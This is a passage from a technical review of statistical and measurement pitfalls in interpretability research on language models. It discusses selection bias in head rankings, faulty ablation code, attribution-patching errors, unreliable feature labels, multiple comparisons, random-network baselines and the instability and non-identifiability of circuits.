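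The cue can influence both whether a model follows it and whether the model's explanation mentions it. Eftekharizadeh therefore analysed the questions where the model followed the cue together with those where it resisted. A drawback is that the researcher had fixed the answer to be explained, so on some questions the model was explaining an answer it hadn't chosen. The paper states that the analysis never filtered on mentions of the cue, but elsewhere it describes the test population as excluding explanations that named the cue. So few explanations named it that any exclusion probably made little difference.

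### Reporting the largest effect

Researchers often measure the effect of every attention head, choose the heads with the largest effects, and report the effects measured on that same data. The reported effects tend to be too large, because a head is more likely to be chosen if random error has pushed its measurement up.

Imagine 144 heads, as in GPT-2 small, none of which has any effect. Each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The probability that all 144 measured effects are below x is

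Φ(x / 0.05)^144

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This equals one half when x is about 0.13, so the largest measured effect will typically be about 0.13, or 2.6 standard errors above zero. The top five heads will have an average effect of about 0.11. On new prompts, the same heads would have an expected effect of zero.

Unlike the collider problem, this error shrinks as the sample grows. Four times as many prompts would halve the errors and reduce the largest effect to about 0.065. The source is therefore random error, which the reporting rule turns into a consistent overestimate. Real heads share the same prompts, so their errors are probably correlated, which would usually make the overestimate smaller. The overestimate also matters less when true effects are large, since an error of 0.05 is trivial for a head that changes the logit difference by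 1.6.

Choosing SAE features by their scores is riskier, because those scores can be very noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored explanations of features in two models, then repeated the process with a new random draw of examples. On three of the four scores, the top 10 or 20 features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who picks "the most interpretable features" this way will mostly pick features that scored well by luck. Averages over all features were more stable.

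The same inflation can occur when researchers choose a layer because an intervention works there. Eftekharizadeh made it a rule never to do this, and instead used a separate set of questions to find the layer where the activations best revealed which option the cue had named. This avoids the inflation, but it tends to favour early layers, where the cue's wording is still easy to read, even though the model may use the information elsewhere.

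The rule is stricter than necessary if chance is the only concern, because researchers can choose a layer by its effect on one set of prompts and measure the effect again on another. However, testing on new prompts probably won't reveal that an intervention works through a dormant pathway.

Eftekharizadeh also set aside test questions that could be analysed only once. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the cue's direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the questions used to settle the design, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0003 to 0.0035. On this scale, changing the cue itself has an effect of 1. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero. Both effects are tiny, so the example is useful mainly for showing that a statistically clear result can disappear on new data.

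The study's wider evidence standard requires comparing the real direction with one fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels. The scrambled direction must produce less than half of the real one's effect, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. In Llama-3.2-3B, the real direction had a clearly larger effect than a random direction that matched the spread of the activations, but the scrambled direction produced 61–76% of the real one's effect. Of the four models, only Llama-3.2-1B passed, and only with a different intervention that replaced the cue's component instead of removing it. There, the real direction changed the activations about 3 to 12 times as much as the controls did, which could explain its larger effect.

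### Random samples, held-out tests and preregistration

Random sampling is the most direct remedy for selective case studies. Researchers define a population of prompts, decide how many to draw, and report the result for every one, including those they couldn't explain. If they understand 25 out of 100 random prompts, they can estimate the method's success rate as 25%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. To name features, they can draw examples from the whole activation range and from several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended.

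A held-out test corrects the inflation from choosing the largest effect. The researcher selects heads on one set of prompts and measures them on another, where the head that measured 0.13 by luck would average zero. Splitting a fixed number of prompts in half raises the error in each measurement from 0.05 to about 0.07, which is usually a minor drawback. The test may also show that the selection was reliable, as in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), where the two sets ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically.

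The held-out prompts should differ from the selection prompts in more than their random seed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used one set of names and sentence templates to choose heads and another to measure their effects, because a head might otherwise do well by responding to a particular name or template. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by attention, ablated the top 32 on one set of prompts and chose eight. On 256 other prompts, ablating these eight did much more damage than ablating matched control heads from the same layers.

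Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, measures and analysis before seeing the data, which makes failed predictions visible. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, registered 22 predictions; 12 passed, 8 failed and 2 could not be scored. If the researchers had reported only the 12 that passed, their theory would have looked much stronger. Preregistration also makes surprising results more credible. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of SAE features in a Gemma model and found the reverse. The researchers had fixed the analysis in advance, so readers have less reason to suspect that they adjusted it until something striking appeared.

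Researchers can still explore their data if they label the results as exploratory. Chen marked every analysis chosen after seeing the results. One was a rule for the fuzzing test that used only the counts of marked tokens and scored 90.5%. Chen then left the rule unchanged, registered a new test on 500 other features, and got 90.2%, so choosing the rule after seeing the results had hardly inflated its score.

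Preregistration can't fix a bad design. Filtering for right answers creates the same false correlation even if the researcher announces the filter beforehand. Preregistration is also poorly suited to the early stages of work like that of Lindsey and colleagues, which is meant to reveal mechanisms nobody would have thought to predict. They didn't preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison. But once a case study has suggested that a model plans its rhymes, other researchers could preregister that claim, with a definition of planning, and test it on randomly chosen poems.

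## Measurement error: faulty code, saturated scores and wrong labels

Preregistration and fresh prompts do not protect against code that ablates something other than the intended head. Epidemiologists would call this information bias in the treatment, as when a pharmacy dispenses the wrong pill but the trial's records list the right one. The outcome can also be mismeasured if the score is already at its limit and cannot show a further change. Labels can be wrong too, as when a feature described as "harmful requests" responds to something else. The comparison with drug trials is weaker for labels, because a drug's composition is known in advance, whereas researchers have to work out what a feature represents before they can name it.

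### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers at every position. The attention block joins these into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. Every number in the result can depend on every head.

Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce one number, 2 and 3, and that the projection outputs their sum and their difference.

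| Intervention | Head outputs | Block's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | (5, −1) |
| Zero head 1 before the projection | (0, 3) | (3, −3) |
| Zero the first number after the projection | (2, 3) | (0, −1) |

The correct ablation removes (2, 2), which is everything head 1 contributed. The faulty one removes (5, 0), which includes part of both heads' contributions and leaves the rest of head 1's in place.

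This mistake is easy to make, because code attached to the whole attention block receives the output after the projection. Juli Huang found it in existing code during an audit and measured its effects in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. GPT-2 small had to continue sequences like "lamp river coat stone. lamp river coat" with "stone". Across all 144 heads, the effects from the faulty code had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. Two random lists of five would also have none in common about 84% of the time, so the faulty code was about as useful as picking heads at random. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and again the lists didn't overlap.

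Repeating the experiment wouldn't reveal the fault, because the code makes the same mistake every time, but a test on a tiny model would. The audit's tests confirm that the code zeroes the requested head's part of the projection's input, leaves the rest of that input unchanged, and restores the original output when switched off. Nobody seems to know how many published results contain this fault.

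### Accuracy at 0% and 99.5%

The same study shows how a score can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of 200 addition problems, so no ablation can reduce its accuracy on addition. An ablation can reduce accuracy on copying only by making some other word more probable than the right one.

The log-probability of the right answer can fall on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 on copying (a probability of about 44%) and −7.44 on addition (about 0.06%). Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered it by an average of 0.41 on copying, enough to reduce a probability of 44% to 29%. The right word could easily still be the most probable at 29%, in which case accuracy wouldn't change.

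A saturated score can also create a false finding. If ablating a head reduces accuracy on copying but can't reduce it on addition, the head will look specific to copying. That would have been misleading here, because ablating the five heads also lowered the log-probability on addition by about 0.27.

The evidence that these heads affect copying is good. Juli Huang chose them on half of the copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half. The average effect was 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets in either comparison had as large an effect as the chosen heads (p = 0.001).

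The evidence that the chosen heads matter for copying in particular is much weaker. Their effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on addition, a difference only weakly distinguishable from the result for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, with 500 prompts per task and a prior commitment to report the result, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, however, the chosen heads passed this test (p = 0.001).

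Both models are small and belong to the same family, and addition was the only comparison task. The study used only zero ablation, so part of the 0.412 may come from putting the network in an unnatural state. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, so they can't use the output of earlier heads, and the study doesn't claim that they perform the copying.

### Probability or logit difference

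Some scores exaggerate certain effects and shrink others even when they are not saturated. Raising a token's logit by 2 multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which takes its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 50% to 88%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the same contribution can therefore look like a gain of about 1 percentage point or about 40, depending on the starting probability.

The choice of score has affected conclusions about how models recall facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact while processing the last token of its subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* patched MLP blocks at each of the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. The last token's effects added up to 4.33 times those of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by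 logit difference. When the researchers corrupted the prompts with random noise instead of swapping the subject, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token looked more important by probability and the middle tokens looked more important by logit difference.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, so measuring effects with it can miss components that work against the right answer. Two heads in the IOI circuit lower the right name's logit. The researchers copied each head's activation from the original run into a corrupted run, where the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so the patch could lower that probability by at most 0.03. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for these heads meant below −0.027. One of the two scored −0.022 and was missed, while logit difference detected both. When the researchers replaced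 all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability started at 0.0005, and probability detected neither head.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses, and that this choice may mean little if several answers are plausible.

### Gradient shortcuts for patching

Measuring every component's patching effect takes at least one run per component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion separate neuron activations. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass to calculate gradients:

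Estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of the score at a)

Here a is a component's activation on the original input and a′ is its activation on the corrupted one. The formula treats the score as a linear function of the activation. Its result is a proxy that is easier to obtain than a direct measurement.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways the proxy can miss an important component. The first is saturation. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first token a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). On the original input s is 6, so the weight is 0.998. On the corrupted input s is −2, so the weight is 0.12. Patching s lowers the weight by 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient-based estimate of the fall is only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

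The second problem is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 5 directly but lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 25%, the estimated total is zero. Two of the most serious misses that Kramár and colleagues corrected were neurons with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

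Their improved method recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. It also repeats the estimate with the gradient through each layer blocked in turn, to disrupt cancellation. The method missed fewer important components in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, although many of the tests used a single pair of prompts. They were less worried about overestimates, because researchers can check the highest-scoring components by patching them properly but will probably never check a component with a very low estimate.

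The size of attribution patching's errors depends on the component and the task. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared attribution patching with real patching on IOI. In a particularly bad case, the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006. Their alternative raised it to 0.956 by replacing the gradients with coefficients that, among other changes, treat attention weights and LayerNorm's scale as constants.

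Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the error to how later layers respond to a patch. They correct for the curve's bend at the starting point by adding ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. They can also divide the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

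| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for it. None of the versions worked well on facts. The uncorrected estimates may still be good enough for finding the main components. On IOI in GPT-2, they identified 19 of the 20 most important heads. They missed the seventh most important, ranking it 27th because they underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

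In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components exactly, then shift the attribution patching estimates for the others by the sample's median error. They do this because many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, the correction reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates.

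The sample has to be representative. When they calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates instead, the error increased in eight of nine settings. They also tried to learn each head's typical error from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on facts, but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large.

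### Labels that don't predict activation

A label should describe what activates a neuron or feature. Its accuracy depends on how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature is active. The highly rated GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested did poorly on both measures. One neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Even within this highly rated group, explanations that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). Vague wording makes labels harder to test, and more than 30% of all the explanations in the dataset contained the phrase "related to".

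SAE features can have the same problem. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones, without showing it any label. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. In a blind comparison, annotators judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its activating passages. The figure for passages that did activate it was 83%.

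Most features therefore did well, but 6% may be an underestimate for SAE features in general. Tian and colleagues excluded almost 80% of their sample, mostly because the features were rare or didn't respond to shortened passages, and they acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. Average sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with more features.

One known cause of wrong labels is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. A "maths" feature might be inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead. *DECODE* (2026) notes that checking one feature at a time misses this, because each feature looks coherent by itself.

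If a feature has low sensitivity, meaning it is inactive on many inputs that fit its label, ablating it can make a causal effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests by using five features, each active on a different fifth of the requests, and researchers label one of these features "harmful requests". Ablating it can prevent at most 20 refusals in 100, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. The researchers might conclude that detecting harm plays a small part in refusal, when it accounts for every refusal.

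Even an accurate label may not identify a feature, because many other features may fit the same description (*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, 2026). In image models, the place where a feature is most active can also be misleading, because attention mixes information from the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose together, not merely an open mouth.

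### Labels that don't predict effects

The text that activates a feature may not reveal the feature's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business competition but promotes words about war. The connection makes sense given phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based only on the activating text would leave out war.

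In one test of whether labels predict effects, researchers steered a model with a feature, then gave a second model the feature's label and asked it to pick the resulting text from three sets. The other two sets were produced with other features, so chance was 33%. For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the second model chose correctly about 49% of the time with the usual labels, which are based on text that activates the feature, and 55–57% of the time with labels based on the words the feature promotes. The usual labels therefore contain some information about effects but are a poor guide to what steering will do. Labels based on promoted words were worse at predicting activation, and combining both kinds gave the best results overall.

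*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature that was active on "Racing Pigeon". Steering with it made the model write about the American robin, and the model still wrote about the robin when the steering strength was increased from 2 to 10.

Huang and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether the model uses the labelled neurons. In their example, the researcher takes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replaces the activations of "year" neurons with those from the same prompt about 2000. If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as random ones, with numbers the only exception. Equally large groups of neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects. The poor result was therefore at least partly due to the labels, not just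 to the small influence of individual neurons.

For features in early layers, labels based on activating text may be especially unreliable guides to the features' effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gave features in two Gemma 2 models one score for how well they matched their inputs and another for how predictably they changed the output. High input scores were typical of early layers, while high output scores appeared mainly in later ones.

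## Chance findings and circuits that change with the sample

Random error shrinks as the number of prompts grows, unlike errors from wrong labels or a bug in the patching code. But even a small random error can produce false findings when a researcher makes many comparisons.

### Testing 144 heads at once

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matters for some task, and a researcher tests each head at the 5% level. Each head then has a 5% chance of appearing to matter, so on average 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 heads will. If the errors are independent, the chance that no head appears to matter is 0.95^144, or about 0.06%. Seven heads are enough for a plausible-looking circuit. Testing smaller units produces more false positives because there are more units to test. Méloux and colleagues count 32,491 possible connections between components in GPT-2 small, so testing each one at the same level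 would give about 1,600 false positives if none mattered.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each head must then be significant at the 0.035% level. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, as in the earlier example of reporting the largest effect, an effect must exceed about 0.18 instead of 0.10. The largest effect in that example, about 0.13, would pass the ordinary threshold but fail the corrected one.

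The correction also hides many real effects between 0.10 and 0.18. Researchers who would rather tolerate a few false positives can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported heads that do nothing. At a rate of 5%, about one head in a list of 20 would be a false positive. Researchers can then retest the listed heads on new prompts.

A head can pass either threshold without being important. Most heads probably change the logits at least slightly, so with enough prompts most of them will pass. Researchers therefore also have to say how large an effect must be to matter.

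### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places it tested.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with a language model. They gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

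These two findings probably have different causes. Testing many directions will produce some correlations by luck, and a Bonferroni correction would remove most of them. The probe's success on new sentences is harder to attribute to luck. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that the activations for "awful" tend to come from negative reviews. The activations do contain this information, but the network didn't learn it. Correcting for multiple comparisons won't remove this kind of result, so researchers need a better baseline than random guessing.

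Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose using random networks as the baseline. The researcher applies the same method to B networks that have the same architecture but random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

This is a negative control, like the random MLP block that Makelov and colleagues used. It would also detect the alignment maps that are flexible enough to fit networks with random weights.

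Some findings passed the test against 20 random networks, and others failed. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The researchers also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. For this test, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers, so the test measured what those layers add. The trained model's final layers passed.

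The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT doesn't represent sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails if even one random network does as well by chance. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks. The paper itself also calls passing this test "a very low bar".

### Interpretable features in random transformers

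Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find features that seem interpretable even in models with random weights. Heap et al., in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), randomised the weights of Pythia models of many sizes in several ways, then trained SAEs on them. In many settings, the features' automatic interpretability scores and the SAEs' accuracy in reconstructing activations were similar to those for trained models.

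An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title makes a narrower, better-supported claim about the scores. Two sets of features can have the same average score and still be very different. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain, and a random transformer could easily produce one because it keeps words distinct. A trained model might have features for more abstract ideas that score no higher. Heap et al. therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing them with features from random networks. They still consider the usual scores useful, but not sufficient to show that an SAE has found features the model learned and uses.

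Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

Neither result shows that any particular feature in a trained model is meaningless. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". That is evidence about those features, whatever the average score. A random transformer couldn't produce this result because it can't name state capitals.

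### How much circuits change

In their 2026 study of circuit discovery as statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues measured how much patching effects vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. They used IOI and a "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect, and often larger than the mean when they estimated the effects with gradients.

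An average can still be reliable with this much variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Circuits are more fragile than averages because a search method must either include or exclude each connection, so a small error can change which borderline connections are included.

The usual measure of how well two circuits agree is the Jaccard index:

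Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

Suppose one circuit has connections a, b, c and d, and another has c, d, e and f. They share two of their six distinct connections, so the index is 0.33, although each circuit has half of its connections in common with the other. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their connections.

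To see how circuits depend on the sample, Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original dataset. They used a gradient-based method to find a circuit for each one. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, but it varied a lot by model and task.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
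| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Almost every version of the method found a circuit with only one connection in GPT-2 small, so the perfect score for that model is less impressive than it looks. Without that score, the average is 0.50.

However, these figures may exaggerate how unstable good circuits are. On IOI, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, so they were poor as well as unstable. When the researchers generated new datasets instead of resampling the original, disagreement fell to 15% and the Jaccard index rose from 0.39 to 0.86. Across models and tasks, the index averaged 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

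Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. This explanation is puzzling, because two resampled datasets should differ about as much as two new ones of the same size. The original and new datasets may have differed in some other way, such as size, in which case 0.561 is a poor guide to how much other circuits would change.

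Changing the method's settings sometimes had a larger effect than changing the data. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the method differed in how they combined scores and in which replacement activations they used. They found circuits of 28 and 10 connections, which shared 3 of 35 distinct connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either one. On IOI, two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.071, but this comparison is less informative because both disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts.

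Some connections were much more stable than others. When the researchers varied several settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they found 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections. The most common connection appeared in 92% of the circuits. They suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

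### A stable circuit may not be unique

Testing more prompts should make a circuit more stable, but other circuits might still explain the behaviour equally well. This problem, called non-identifiability, remains even with unlimited data. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, a circuit with only the first head and a circuit with only the second will both match the model on every prompt.

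A circuit that changes with the sample can be a symptom of non-identifiability, but sampling noise can also cause the change. A stable circuit doesn't rule out non-identifiability either. If two heads can do the same job, a search method that always prefers one will find the same circuit every time and miss the other. A more direct check is to exclude part of the circuit, search again and see whether a different circuit also works.

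Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked for alternatives by listing every circuit in networks small enough to allow this. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. When the researchers interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

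The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be calculated as "at least one input is true, but not both" or as "the first is true and the second isn't, or the reverse". Both algorithms passed a patching test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to match them to the network's units.

Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

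The count of 85 overstates the disagreement, because if you add a connection with no effect to a perfect circuit, you get another perfect circuit. But this can't explain why two different algorithms both passed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues also report that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

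Non-identifiability affects some claims much more than others. The effect of patching a given head on a given pair of prompts is identifiable, but the claim that the model performs the task in that head is not identifiable if another set of components would also be enough to perform it.

### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Two circuits can have different connections but represent the same explanation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue sequences such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers made separate datasets from rarer and more common words, plus a mixed one, and searched for a circuit three times per dataset in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

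The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. Circuits for the same frequency range overlapped slightly more than circuits for different ranges, by 0.013 to 0.032 in Jaccard index, depending on the model. The difference was statistically clear in all five models. A researcher who compared only the connections might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words differently.

The researchers tested whether the connections unique to one range helped mainly with words in that range. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, adding these connections to those common to all ranges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words from their own range and 73 points on other words. Across the five models, the gain on other words was 81–97% as large as the gain on their own. Repeated searches on the same range gave similar evidence. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared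 in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other searches' test data as on its own.

They also swapped activations at the final position between prompts from different ranges. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as for swaps within a range. Connections from induction heads and the earlier heads they depend on were overrepresented among those common to all ranges, which supports the usual explanation of how models copy.

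A positive control makes the negative result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and the researchers' tests detected the difference.

But the circuits weren't completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. They didn't test whether the models process rare and common words differently at particular token positions or within a component. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found different circuits that worked across ranges, but both tasks are simple.

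How researchers run a circuit can hide differences between circuits. Many studies keep all the outputs of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In one study, doing this with the connections common to all ranges gave accuracy 22 to 85 points higher than keeping only those connections. Such a score is weak evidence for a claim about particular connections.

Different explanations of the XOR network involved different algorithms, whereas the Pythia circuits contained different connections but probably copied in the same way. A low Jaccard index can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should also test each circuit on the other circuit's prompts.

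### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), developed three strict tests for an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other about equally often. With the tolerance they used, the circuit should win on 40–60% of prompts.
- **Independence:** after the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
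- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit, which they assume to be useless. This test uses a Bonferroni correction because it covers many connections.

Researchers ran three tests on six published circuits. The two circuits from transformers compiled from known programs mostly passed. An induction circuit in a very small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of the greater-than circuit's without much effect on faithfulness.

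A pass on these strict tests can be misleading, because each test assumes that the circuit is ideal and fails it only if the data contradict that assumption. Suppose a circuit beats the full model on 30% of prompts, which is outside the tolerance. With 20 prompts (6 wins), the equivalence test gives a p-value of about 0.26, so the circuit passes. With 200 prompts (60 wins), the p-value is below 0.01, so it fails. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit. A circuit could also pass the equivalence test by scoring far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

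Their more flexible tests start from the opposite assumption, so a circuit passes only if there is evidence for it. One requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits, though imperfect, passed this test even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections.

### Checking the results before the experiment is over

Most tests assume that the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance. But a researcher may check the results every 100 prompts and stop once they look convincing. With ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is about 19%, because random error can cross the threshold at any of the ten checks.

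Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with confidence sequences, which are series of intervals designed to be valid at every sample size at once. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version adds and subtracts

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here n is the number of prompts so far and δ is the total chance of error the researcher will accept. The formula divides δ among all possible sample sizes, so the researcher can stop at any point. With δ = 5% and 1,000 prompts, the interval is ±0.095, compared with ±0.043 for a similar interval with the sample size fixed in advance.

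A more complicated version of the interval uses the actual spread of the scores and can be much narrower. Asiaee tested IOI circuits by copying their activations from the original run into a corrupted one and measuring how much of the original logit difference returned. For a circuit of 13 heads, 102 prompts were enough to establish an average recovery of at least 90% with the narrower intervals, compared with 1,875 prompts with the simple version.

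The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. This would bias the average toward failure, so the method weights each result by the intervention's intended frequency divided by its actual frequency. If researchers test an intervention at twice its intended frequency, each of its results counts half as much.

The guarantee covers only random error in the chosen score. In Asiaee's experiments on an image classifier, one simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are legitimate measures of different things. For the IOI circuits, Asiaee also counted any recovery above 100% as exactly 100%. This simplifies the calculation but hides prompts where the circuit is too strong, a problem Miller and colleagues found in the same task.

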